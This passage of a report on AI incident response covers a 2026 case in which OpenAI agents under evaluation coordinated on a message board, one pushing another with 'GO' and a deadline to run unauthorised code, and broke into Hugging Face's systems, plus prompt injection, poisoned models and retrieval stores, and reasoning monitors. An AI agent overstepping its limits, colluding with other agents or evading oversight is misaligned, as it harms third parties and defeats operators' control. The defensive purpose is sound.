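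Investigators rarely get a record like this when the attacker is a person. But if someone hijacks a company's agent with a planted instruction, the transcript may contain both the instruction and the agent's response to it. Whoever runs the agent controls the transcript. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to the transcripts and contributed to Hugging Face's account of the incident, but does not mention giving Hugging Face the transcripts.

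### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of SI agents (the US government calls AI "super intelligence", or SI). *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the guidance is particularly relevant to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Both kinds took part in the July attack.

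The first two practices concern preparation. Under practice 1, companies restrict what agents can access, limit their communication and network connections, and test these controls before relying on them. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Under practice 2, which covers people, companies decide in advance what counts as an incident and how severe it is, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report problems. NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to define near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents. By that standard, the alert of 27 June should have counted as at least a near-miss.

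For detection, practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity, and practice 4 is to check and protect the monitors. OpenAI is expanding software that reads its agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. Staff who receive a serious alert are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but its researchers have improved their monitoring methods by studying this incident, so this doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one.

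When an incident occurs, companies should collect, retain and analyse evidence (practice 5) and stop the unwanted activity (practice 6). OpenAI did both in July, but the 30-minute rule would have required it to pause the activity much sooner. OpenAI is also building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

The only recovery practice, the seventh, is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. It might have helped most in early July. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found before 7 July, but its leaders did not know the agents were communicating, so nobody could check that the fix had stopped the communication.

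The last three practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are voluntary, although statutory reporting deadlines may apply separately.

### Which practices apply to attacks

The guidance covers "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent leaks files because of a prompt injection or a backdoor someone planted in the model, its actions count as instructed, so the attack is outside the definition unless uninstructed actions are its main cause.

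Separating control incidents from conventional cybersecurity incidents makes sense for deciding who should study the cause, but it is less helpful at the start of an incident. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether criminals were directing the agents, and a provider looking at strange behaviour may not know for weeks whether its model contains a backdoor. The same event can also belong to both categories. OpenAI had a control incident, while Hugging Face had a conventional cybersecurity incident that OpenAI's agents caused.

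Messages between agents make it even harder to tell whether an agent acted uninstructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The message resembled a prompt injection, but it came from another agent under test. Since no outside adversary was involved, the incident probably still counts as uninstructed.

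Most of the practices are useful in either case, with some changes when an attacker is involved.

| Practice | Use in an attack on an AI system |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Narrow permissions also limit a hijacked agent. Clear instructions help less, because the attacker's text competes with them |
| 2. Readiness | Useful as it stands, but drills should include an opponent who reacts |
| 3. Monitoring | Useful, though a hijacked agent's actions may look like ordinary work |
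| 4. Protecting monitors | More important, because an attacker can write text intended to mislead a monitor |
| 5. Evidence | Responders must also save the attacker's message, document or training data |
| 6. Shutdown | Not enough alone, since the attacker may still have passwords |
| 7. Checks before resuming | Responders must also remove planted text and confirm that the model is clean |
| 8. Affected parties | Useful as it stands |
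| 9. Government | Useful, and police may be able to pursue the attacker |
| 10. Public information | Useful, but some details may have to wait until there is a fix |

The reporting channel in practice 2 would probably help soonest. It might have shortened the response to EchoLeak, and Hugging Face could have used it to send OpenAI the server name from its logs.

### Whether the guidance neglects victims

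In an opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". This is only partly fair, because practice 8 is about coordinating with affected parties and the reporting channel in practice 2 is meant to receive information from them. Practice 10 can also help victims who do not yet know that an agent has been in their systems.

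But these are all tasks for the company that runs the agents. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so a victim will find little in it about its own first steps. Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, lock out the agents and warn its users before OpenAI knew there was a victim to coordinate with. Practice 8 could not have helped until 20 July, and Hugging Face had contained the break-in by then.

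Practice 9 has a similar weakness, because a developer can't notify the government of an attack it hasn't noticed. In July, the victim contacted the authorities first. An official who received reports from both the developer and the victim could compare them, but only if the victim's report included technical details such as server names and stolen credentials.

Once OpenAI understood its role, it cooperated with Hugging Face, notified other services and published a detailed account. Smaller victims may have less influence over a developer, so a better version of practice 8 would list what they should receive promptly: the accounts and files the agents touched, the times, the credentials they took and the location of any copied data. It would also have the developer preserve the relevant transcripts and let the victim, or an investigator acting for it, examine them. The developer could keep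 unrelated research secrets private while still disclosing what its agents did on someone else's machines.

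## How to triage behaviour, infrastructure logs and user records together

In several cases, a company already had the decisive record when the trouble began, but nobody connected it with the symptoms for days. Anthropic's deployment history contained the load-balancing change on the day complaints jumped, and Hugging Face had blocked requests from an OpenAI server the day before the break-in. Joint triage means comparing such records within hours. The procedure below combines lessons from the cases with published advice, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

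1. Confirm that the system's behaviour has changed, and write down when the team became aware of it.
2. Save the evidence that will disappear first.
3. Fix a time window that begins with the last sound measurement.
4. Join the companies' records by session identifier and model version.
5. List the rival causes, including innocent ones.
6. Contain the harm with the mildest measure that will stop it.
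7. Ask the other companies specific questions.

The order is flexible, but containment comes first if people could get hurt, as in the boiler case. Someone should also make a first call to the other companies within the hour, because their logs expire too.

### Confirming that something has changed

In April 2026 Microsoft listed four warning signals that ordinary security monitoring does not cover: unusual patterns in a model's output, a spike in user reports, a shift in content filters' confidence scores, and unexpected behaviour after an update. Many organisations don't yet monitor for these signals and may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

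Security teams may underestimate the value of complaints as evidence. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. People also had a lower false alarm rate (6.6%) than the monitors (11.0%). Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the monitors have probably improved since.

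About one in seven human reports went to the wrong team and had to be reassigned, compared with roughly one in eleven automatic alerts, which usually named the failing service. A complaint form that captures the time, the session and the model's exact answer would reduce these errors.

Searching the stored answers is an easier and more reliable way to confirm a change than asking the customer's question again. The software firm could count the answers that mention both an alarm and a battery. If it finds, for example, two in the previous month and 40 since Saturday, something has changed, even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

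Other signals are more ambiguous. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's Copilot playbook treats more than 50 events per user in an hour as worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated workflow can produce as many. A burst of refusals followed by a successful request is more suspicious, and Meghnagi and colleagues consider it a classic sign that someone is using prompts to bypass a model's restrictions.

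A problem that goes away may still have been a real incident. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 19.7% ended because the service recovered by itself. The team should therefore save the evidence even if the bad answers stop.

### What to save first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime copy memory first, then disks, then archives, following the order of volatility in RFC 3227, a 2002 internet guideline. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* adapts this order to AI systems in nine steps. The last column applies these steps to the boiler case.

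| Evidence, shortest-lived first | How long it lasts | Who could save it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory (the AI chip's intermediate results) | Often less than one request | Practically nobody, unless engineers prepared for it |
| 2. Context window (all the text the model received for one answer) | One request, unless someone logs it | Software firm |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Moments, unless a recording was running | Software firm or cloud provider |
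| 4. Ordinary memory of the serving machines and agent software | Until the program stops | Whoever runs the program |
| 5. Logs of requests and answers | Until the deletion date, if they exist | Software firm and model provider |
| 6. Retrieval store | Until the next edit | Software firm |
| 7. Agent's memory and record of its actions | Varies with the agent software | Software firm |
| 8. Model weights and saved versions | Long | Model provider |
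| 9. Training data and its history | Longest | Model provider |

The team should start with the shortest-lived evidence it can access. For the software firm, that means immediately checking that the system is logging the full context window, because the firm cannot recover unlogged requests.

The firm should adjust the middle of the list according to how soon each record could change or be deleted. A request log kept for 90 days can wait until the afternoon, but an attacker could restore the original manual page at any moment. The firm should therefore export the manuals first, which may take only a few minutes. It should also export an agent's memory before the log if each new conversation can change that memory.

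Dehghantanha and Homayoun also describe a "volatility reachability inversion". Short-lived evidence survives only if somebody arranged before the incident to record it, while lasting evidence, which often reveals the most about poisoning, usually stays with the model's developer. The boiler maker's customers are the first to suffer, but the boiler maker has neither the context windows nor the training data. The problem is worst when the model itself was poisoned. If someone instead planted a page or hid an instruction in an e-mail, the best evidence is in the context window, which the software firm can record without the model provider's help.

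People's memories fade too. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an anonymous checklist that calls itself "not yet battle-tested", recommends that witnesses write their accounts separately, before they discuss the incident or read the AI's explanation of it. It also advises against asking an agent early on why it did something. The answer may be false, as Grok's were, and the question adds new text to the record that investigators are trying to preserve.

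### Fixing the window and joining the records

The time window should start with the last evidence that the system was working. If the boiler assistant last gave a sound answer about alarms on Thursday at 17:00, the window starts then, even though the first customer complained on Monday. The team converts every time to UTC and lists every change that any of the companies made in the window: releases, edits to prompts and documents, new settings and new accounts. The list has to include routine changes, because the change that did the most damage to Claude looked harmless. If the team seriously suspects that a password was stolen, it extends the window back, since thieves often wait before using one.

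The next task is to find out what the bad answers have in common. A good method, borrowed from epidemiology, is to compare them with sound answers on the same subject from the same days. For example, the firm could look up its 40 bad answers and 40 sound ones by session identifier.

| Feature (invented numbers) | Bad answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Came from the model's new version | 29 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
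| Drew on page 212 of the manuals | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The new version produced about three-quarters of both the bad answers and the sound ones, so an engineer who looked only at the bad answers might have blamed it without good reason. Page 212 is a much more likely cause, and the infrastructure logs should show which account last edited it and where that person logged in from.

This comparison is easy only if the identifiers exist. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend distributed tracing, which gives each request an identifier that every component passes on. Each action, such as a document search or a tool call, becomes a "span", and the spans with the same identifier form a "trace" of the whole request. OpenTelemetry is a widely used framework for this. Tracing is particularly useful when an attack passes through several agents, because each agent's step may look harmless by itself.

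Without a shared identifier, the team has to match records by account and time. TechInformed reports that one pattern in Microsoft's playbook is an AI service revealing credentials and someone listing the account's keys within an hour. That could be a thief using the credentials. But if staff list keys ten times a day at random moments, there is a 34% chance that at least one listing falls in any given hour, so a match in time is only a reason to look further. The team can't match the boiler assistant's records by account, because visitors to a public website don't log in.

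### What each cause predicts

With the records joined, the team can compare them with what each explanation would predict.

| Cause | Behaviour | Infrastructure logs | Interaction records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Bad on one subject or after a trigger, in every product that uses this version | Probably no intrusion at the time of the complaints | Ordinary questions and sound passages; bad answers may share a trigger phrase |
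| Prompt injection | Bad only when the model has read the attacker's text | Usually nothing unusual | An instruction in a message, e-mail, web page or other text |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Bad when the application fetches a certain document | An edit or upload to the collection | Bad answers share a passage |
| Stolen credentials | Possibly normal; depends on what the thief changed | Unfamiliar logins, new keys, extra spending | Requests that nobody at the company made |
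| Provider's silent update | Different on many subjects from one date onward | A release at the provider, no change at the customer | Same questions, different answers before and after |
| Serving fault | Garbled or poor answers, often intermittent | A change in routing, settings or hardware; errors cluster on some machines | Complaints with no common subject |
| Ordinary model error | Wrong about as often as before | Nothing relevant | A hard question, or one the documents don't answer |

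These are tendencies, and several causes can be present at once. An attacker with a stolen password may edit a retrieval store, and then both rows apply. Microsoft warns that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating a single defect, so responders shouldn't wait for certainty before acting.

Similar symptoms can also have different causes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models write gibberish, but according to Chen and colleagues, a faulty GPU can do the same. Prompt injection is easy to miss when the user has done nothing odd. Microsoft (2026) cites a calendar invitation containing hostile instructions, which Google's Gemini read as context while answering an innocent question. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that investigators who can see only questions and answers will struggle to tell a contaminated document from a fault in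 an outside service or a fact the model made up.

For the pairs that are easiest to confuse, a cheap test often helps more than another hour of discussion.

| Possible causes | Cheapest test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model or poisoned retrieval store | Replay the questions on a copy without the suspect page | If the bad answers stop, the page is probably to blame |
| Poisoned retrieval store or prompt injection | Read the text that the model received | False facts suggest the first, instructions the second; a page can contain both |
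| Poisoned model or serving fault | Try the same version on another cloud platform | A backdoor in the weights should appear on both |
| Poisoned model or silent update | Ask 100 questions on unrelated subjects and compare the answers with saved ones | Broad changes suggest an ordinary update |
| Silent update or serving fault | Send one question 100 times at the lowest temperature | A mixture of good and bad answers suggests that only some servers are faulty |
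| Prompt injection or ordinary model error | Replay the question without the e-mail, web page or attachment | If the mistake remains, the outside text probably didn't cause it |
| Stolen credentials or an authorised change | Telephone the owner of the account | The owner will usually know whether they made the change |

Each replay needs many attempts and should run on a copy with the tools disconnected, so that the test doesn't book real repairs. Some results have a second explanation. For instance, a provider that releases an update gradually will also produce a mixture of old and new answers. Broad changes make poisoning less likely but don't rule it out, because a poisoned version can also arrive in an ordinary update.

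Silent updates belong on the list because they are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* checked 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. Two providers were asked about the changes, and both declined to share details. The paper estimates that its test costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. For services that don't return token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues say their method costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Either test has to be running before the incident, because a model's earlier behaviour can't be measured afterwards.

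### How likely an attack is

A team rarely has proof of an attack in the first hours, but it can estimate how strongly the evidence points to one. The numbers in the following example are all invented.

Monitoring software flags the boiler assistant's answers about alarms. Suppose 5% of such alerts turn out to be attacks, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 19. For each new piece of evidence, the team estimates how likely that evidence would be with and without an attack. They divide the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

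The cloud provider reports a login from an unfamiliar address on the night before the first bad answer. The team expects such a login in 40% of attacks and 2% of innocent cases, so it is 20 times as likely under attack. This raises the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 20:19, which is a probability of 20/39, or about 51%.

The software firm then discovers that the bad answers all drew on a page someone had edited that night. The team would expect this in 50% of attacks and 10% of innocent cases, a ratio of 5. If the two findings are independent, the odds of an attack become 100 to 19, a probability of 100/119, or about 84%.

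"Independent" here means that, once we assume there was an attack, or assume there wasn't, one finding makes the other no more likely. That is doubtful here, because a contractor may have logged in from a hotel to update the manuals and made a mistake, which would innocently explain both the login and the edit. Suppose 40% of innocent cases with an unfamiliar login also involve such an edit, instead of 10%, while the figure for attacks stays at 50%. The second ratio is then 1.25, the odds become 25 to 19, and the probability of an attack is about 57%.

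Records from two companies, or from two of the three kinds of evidence, are not necessarily independent. In the extreme case, the second company has logged the same login again, so its record has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 51%. The best next step is to check for a shared explanation, here by phoning the contractor. If the contractor did not log in, both findings point much more strongly to an attack.

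The result also depends heavily on what share of such alerts are attacks. If only 1% were, the same two findings would raise the probability of an attack to 17% and then to 50%, even if the findings were independent.

In-Q-Tel's analysis, presented by Brennen, found that 95% of 169 reported incidents up to 2021 were unintentional, but it is a poor source for the starting figure. The remaining 5% matches the example's figure only by coincidence. The analysis is old, skewed toward public blunders, and counts incidents rather than alerts, which occur much earlier and more often and mostly never become news. It also combines all kinds of AI system, although a public chatbot that reads strangers' e-mails attracts more attacks than an internal forecasting tool.

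Larger collections have the same limitation. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 reviewed cases of real-world harm rather than on alerts. The Microsoft data are closer to what a response team sees. Chen and colleagues sorted the causes of severe incidents into infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' incorrect use (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%). Attacks have no category of their own, but the study was about reliability, and a cloud company may well record break-ins elsewhere.

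A company's own closed alerts are the best source of starting figures, even if there are only a few dozen. Until it has those, it should try several figures and see whether its decision changes.

### Shutting down or watching

The estimated chance of an attack will often not change the decision. False advice about carbon monoxide is as dangerous when it comes from a bad update as when it comes from an attacker, so the software firm should block it whether the chance of an attack is 5% or 84%. The estimate matters more for measures that make sense only against an attacker, such as cancelling every key, rebuilding machines or calling the police.

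The team needs a measure of severity to keep its response in proportion to the harm. Meghnagi and colleagues point to a scale from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The scale rates five kinds of impact from 1 to 4 (the AI's performance, data, availability, reputation and finance, and the work of repair) and uses the highest score. It leaves out physical harm to people, so the boiler incident might score highly only because it damages the company's reputation. A company whose product gives safety advice should add physical harm as a sixth category. Microsoft similarly argues that who is affected, and how, matters more than the usual security measures suggest.

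Published advice conflicts on what to do first. Microsoft wants containment to start at once, with the investigation running alongside, while CoSAI wants forensic copies before containment. Usually a team can do both by choosing a measure that leaves the evidence intact. AI Investigations arranges the options for an agent from mildest to most destructive:

1. Revoke its credentials at the services it uses, so that it keeps running but can do nothing there.
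2. Disconnect it from the network.
3. Suspend the program with its memory intact.
4. Kill the program or switch off the machine, and accept that some evidence will be lost.

The first option is usually best. Asking the agent to stop is not on the list because the agent may ignore the request. Even after a shutdown, responders have to look for scheduled tasks, other agents, new accounts and software that the agent may have left active elsewhere.

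Watching an attacker for longer makes sense if the team can see everything the attacker does, can cut them off within seconds, and is risking only its own data. These conditions rarely hold for a public assistant. They did not hold at OpenAI on 19 July either, when the agents kept reading secrets for hours after the alert.

A middle option is to move the suspicious session to an isolated copy of the assistant with false data and tools that do nothing. CoSAI lists this kind of deception as a type of playbook a company can write, but none of its six sample playbooks covers it. Building the copy during an incident would take too long, so this is realistic only for companies that have prepared one in advance.

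Microsoft divides its response into three stages. Within the first hour, staff block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the measures to thousands of related items, mostly through automation. They then correct the cause, which can take much longer. Microsoft considers lists of blocked phrases useful only as a stopgap, and recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage.

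In Chen's data, engineers already seem to work this way. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. More often they restored an earlier version, changed a setting or improvised.

### Limits on reading prompts

This triage depends on someone being allowed to read the conversations, which Anthropic's privacy rules restricted. Microsoft also acknowledges that AI systems often log little, delete their logs soon and anonymize users.

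A team can limit the intrusion on users' privacy by starting with metadata: times, session identifiers, model versions, document titles and tool calls. Once software has found the 40 bad and 40 sound answers, comparing them takes little more than this metadata. Staff then read only the relevant conversations, and the company records who opened which ones. In the boiler case they might read ten, which is far easier to justify than reading a month of customers' messages.

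Masking personal details is sensible but can hide evidence. Replacing every e-mail address with asterisks, for example, also removes the address to which an attacker told the assistant to send data. It is better to replace each address with a code that stays the same wherever the address appears and that a few authorised people can reverse. An investigator can then see that the same unknown address appears in twelve sessions without learning any customer's identity.

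Retention periods differ between companies and even between products. Microsoft keeps certain audit records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, but only if the customer has switched on pay-as-you-go billing. Many model providers may keep their logs for 30 days or less, according to AI Investigations. It therefore recommends sending the provider a preservation request on the first day, naming the account and time window and asking the provider to keep the records until the investigation ends.

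### What to ask the other companies

Investigators who ask a developer a general question tend to get an answer too general to help them. In another of the Japan AI Safety Institute's invented scenarios, a company's planning agent follows an instruction hidden in a report and ships goods in the middle of the night. As with the call-centre assistant, the developer replies that the model is normal, and the investigation stalls.

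The software firm in the boiler case should instead send session identifiers, times in UTC and the reported model version. It can ask the model provider which version and servers actually handled the 40 bad requests, what the provider released or reconfigured between Thursday and Monday, and whether other customers have reported similar answers. It needs the cloud provider's records of logins, file changes and new keys in the same period, with the source address of each. None of this requires sending customers' messages to another company.

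If the model provider still says the model is working normally, the firm can pick two sessions with nearly the same question, one answered badly and one answered well, and ask the provider how its handling of them differed.

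## Who decides, who acts and who must be told

A precise question about two sessions is useful only if it reaches someone at the model provider who is allowed to open the logs and answer it. In the boiler case, it could easily go to a support desk and wait behind billing questions. Companies can avoid this by agreeing in advance who makes decisions inside each company and what the companies owe one another. Some must also report to the authorities, in a few cases within hours.

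### Roles inside one organisation

An ordinary response team has an incident commander who runs the response, security analysts, a lawyer, and someone who speaks to customers and the press. An AI incident calls for four more roles:

- A machine-learning engineer knows which model versions are in service, can replay conversations on a copy and can restore an earlier version.
- A data scientist knows where the training data and documents came from, and what the system's answers normally look like in bulk.
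- The owner of the application knows its instructions and tools, and what customers lose while it is off.
- Someone has the authority to take the model offline at any hour.

The incident commander can hold the authority to order a shutdown. In a small software firm, one engineer may fill the other three roles, as long as a colleague can step in when the engineer is asleep or on holiday. The person who can order a shutdown needs a deputy most of all. In July 2025, xAI noticed Grok's antisemitic replies in the morning but did not pause the bot until the evening. A duty manager with clear authority might have shortened that delay.

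CoSAI's incident response framework includes a sample table of who does what. "Responsible" people do the work, the "accountable" person has the final say and answers for the result, "consulted" people give advice, and "informed" people receive updates.

| Activity | Incident commander | Machine-learning engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
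| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

The table is an example, and most companies should change it in a few places. In the table, lawyers are only told that someone has declared an incident, but some reporting deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of the problem, so a lawyer should join the first call. The commander can reasonably consult lawyers before a shutdown in a dispute over biased answers, but should be free to act first when people could get hurt.

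The engineer has the final say over the technical investigation, which makes sense because few commanders can judge a model's behaviour. But the same engineer may have released the change that caused the problem, so someone from another team should check the deployment records. The table also omits the application's owner, whom the commander should consult before a shutdown because somebody has to arrange a substitute, such as extra staff in the boiler maker's call centre.

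Agents can do damage before a team has time to meet and decide what to do. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) gives a sample scale of five interventions for agents. At the fourth level, the incident commander halts an agent within ten seconds of a safety violation, and at the fifth, the head of security or another executive orders an immediate emergency shutdown. People can't act this quickly unless they are already watching the agent. In practice, an executive would have to approve a shutdown rule beforehand, and software or the engineer on duty would apply it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is slower but more realistic for human reviewers.

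### One accountable party for each component

The Shared Responsibility Framework is mainly meant to divide work between companies, which CoSAI's earlier framework covered in one paragraph. The newer framework separates an AI system into five layers, each made up of components such as login systems or content filters. Each component should have exactly one accountable party.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Mainly accountable in the boiler case |
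|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Company policy, industry rules, staff training | Boiler maker |
| Information | Data classification, access, rules on use | Boiler maker |
| Application | The assistant's design, tools and safeguards | Software firm |
| Platform | Computers, model serving, fine-tuning | Cloud provider and model provider |
| Model provider | Training data, weights, known weaknesses | Model provider |

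CoSAI explains the idea with a customer-service chatbot. An attacker uses prompt injection to get past the chatbot's safeguards and extract personal data from a connected database. Four parties are then accountable for different things:

- The model provider answers for how easily the base model gives in to injections, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage can spread.
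- The application developer answers for filters, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deployer answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having a response procedure.

Each company can repair its own part of the system without admitting that it caused the whole incident. This is better than the usual argument, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. The division also matches what each company can do. An application developer can restrict access to a database the same day, while nobody can yet make a language model immune to prompt injection.

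But the example leaves open who declares the incident, who tells the people whose data leaked, and who decides that the chatbot may return. An appendix does include the question of who is responsible for detection, containment and eradication, as a sample prompt that readers can give to an AI model together with the framework. Two companies that tried this during the same incident could easily get different answers.

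### A cause that spans several layers

The rule is harder to apply when several components fail together. Suppose a thief steals a password from one of the software firm's contractors and uses it to change page 212 of the boiler manuals. The same weekend, the model provider releases a version that quotes documents more literally, and the software firm's filter for dangerous advice misses the new wording. If any one of these events had not happened, few customers would have received the dangerous advice.

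CoSAI's tables assign these components to different companies. The organisation that uses a product is accountable for identity and access management, so the boiler maker would be accountable for a password at another firm. The software firm is accountable for its filter, and the model provider for the safety of the model. Accountability for the false page is less clear because two entries apply. The application developer is accountable for retrieved documents in a finished product, but the entry is "shared" when a customer builds on someone else's platform. The boiler maker bought a finished product, and the software firm built that product on a platform.

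In another exception, the agent platform's supplier and the application developer share accountability for the behaviour of the most autonomous agents. A list of the evidence companies should keep also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Sharing a layer may be harmless, since the two parties can divide its many components between them, but an agent's behaviour is hard to divide.

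The rule is still a good way to assign repairs once the cause is known. During the incident, someone also has to be accountable for the whole response. The application provider seems the best default, because it holds most of the interaction records and has contracts with the companies on both sides. The deployer should keep the right to switch off its own assistant at any time. If several customers report the same fault, the model provider should lead the response instead, since no customer can see the others' evidence. A small application provider may be unable to run a serious investigation, so its contract can name an outside firm to do it.

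Customers are unlikely to care about the division of responsibility. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. The airline had to pay the customer $812.02 after a Canadian ruling. The boiler maker should expect similar treatment, whichever supplier was at fault.

### Incident duties in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, divides the work differently in its AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, from June 2026, contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Ten of them, SEF-01 to SEF-10, concern security incidents, from writing the policy to keeping contact lists up to date. The matrix gives every company the same basic duties and adds others according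 to the company's role. One role is the orchestrated service provider, which runs the systems between a model and an application, for instance by deploying new model versions.

| Company | Main incident duties | In the boiler case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Quarantine and roll back compromised models, tell customers about tampering, supply forensic evidence | Show how it checked the weekend's release |
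| Orchestrated service provider | Record each handover of a model, disclose breaches of the pipeline with the period of exposure | Show which version answered each session |
| Application provider | Look for deeper faults behind complaints, pass on model versions and session details, tell users how the incident affected them | Send the bad sessions to the model provider |
| Cloud provider | Duties common to all, including joint triage and secure incident records | Supply the login records |

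The matrix gives more useful guidance on evidence than the Shared Responsibility Framework does. Under SEF-08, a model provider should give customers forensic evidence of how far a compromise extends and a verified report on containment, so "the model is normal" would not be an adequate reply. Under SEF-09, the application provider should add details such as the model version and session to its records so that companies further up the chain can investigate. SEF-04 calls for companies to include their suppliers in exercises.

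SEF-06 calls for centralised coordination of triage among these companies, which is close to what the boiler case needs. But the Cloud Security Alliance names no coordinator, and a rule making one party accountable would help here. Model providers must notify customers "within defined timelines", but the matrix doesn't set the number of hours. Application providers must also give users a verified confirmation of any rollback. A provider could not honestly give that confirmation if an attacker poisoned the training data before the oldest backup was made.

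Both documents are voluntary, so a customer who wants to rely on them has to write them into a contract. The matrix has the practical advantage of coming with instructions for auditors, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), so the customer can ask for an assessment instead of taking a supplier's word.

### Contract terms for joint triage

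A supplier can refuse to hand over logs, or take a month to do so, unless its contract says otherwise. The Cloud Security Alliance wants service agreements to cover change management, logging, incident procedures and audit rights, among other subjects. The terms below make these subjects specific enough for responders to use. The figures are suggestions and do not come from any standard.

| Subject | Possible term | Reason |
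|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A named security contact and a deputy, reachable at any hour, whom both sides call twice a year as a test | Aim and Microsoft lost time over EchoLeak while looking for the right teams |
| Response time | A person acknowledges an urgent report within an hour and gives a technical answer within a day | An automatic reply doesn't contain anything |
| Log retention | Ninety days, and longer for named sessions if the customer asks | An attack may begin weeks before the first complaint |
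| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new versions, and a dated record of changes to routing, hardware and settings | Claude's faults in 2025 came from changes of the second kind |
| Evidence on request | The version, servers and settings behind a list of sessions, and a hash of the model file | Customers cannot obtain these themselves |
| Rollback | The previous version stays available for 60 days after a replacement | A customer can step back without waiting for the provider to agree |

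The last term would settle many disputes over rollback. A model provider can't reasonably change a model for every customer at the request of one, but it can keep the old version running so that this customer can switch back to it. The provider should be able to withdraw the old version if it turns out to be poisoned too.

A company's promises to its customers also have to match what its suppliers have promised it. If the model provider has three days to supply evidence, the software firm cannot safely promise the boiler maker an answer in one day. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that application providers pass their customers' requirements on to their own suppliers and keep a register that links each customer's contract to the supplier contracts it depends on.

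A small software firm can seldom negotiate with a large model provider, so it depends on the provider's published terms. In their standard data-protection terms in 2025, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services promised to give notice of a security incident "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the same phrase for companies that process personal data for others. These promises cover breaches of the customer's data, so if a poisoned model gives dangerous advice but exposes no data, the terms may not require the provider to tell anyone.

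Published promises about model changes are also limited. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That gives customers time to move to a newer one, but it doesn't warn them of faults in a model that keeps its name, like those that appeared in Claude that August. A firm that can't get better terms can still keep its own logs and have another provider's model ready as a backup.

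EU law should eventually strengthen the position of some customers. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of its model must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article does not mention incident logs, but these providers will have to report serious incidents, so they have a good argument for including logs in the agreement.

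### Reporting deadlines

CoSAI warns that reporting rules differ by country, industry and level of government, and advises companies to consult a lawyer. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents, and its start date is one reason to seek legal advice. When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it expected the duty to begin in August 2026.

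An amending law has since delayed the obligations for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those in certain regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The legal alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new date for stand-alone systems applies to three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in another chapter, so the delay does not formally cover it. But in practice it has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because one of the delayed sections contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Orrick adds that systems already on the market by then will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later.

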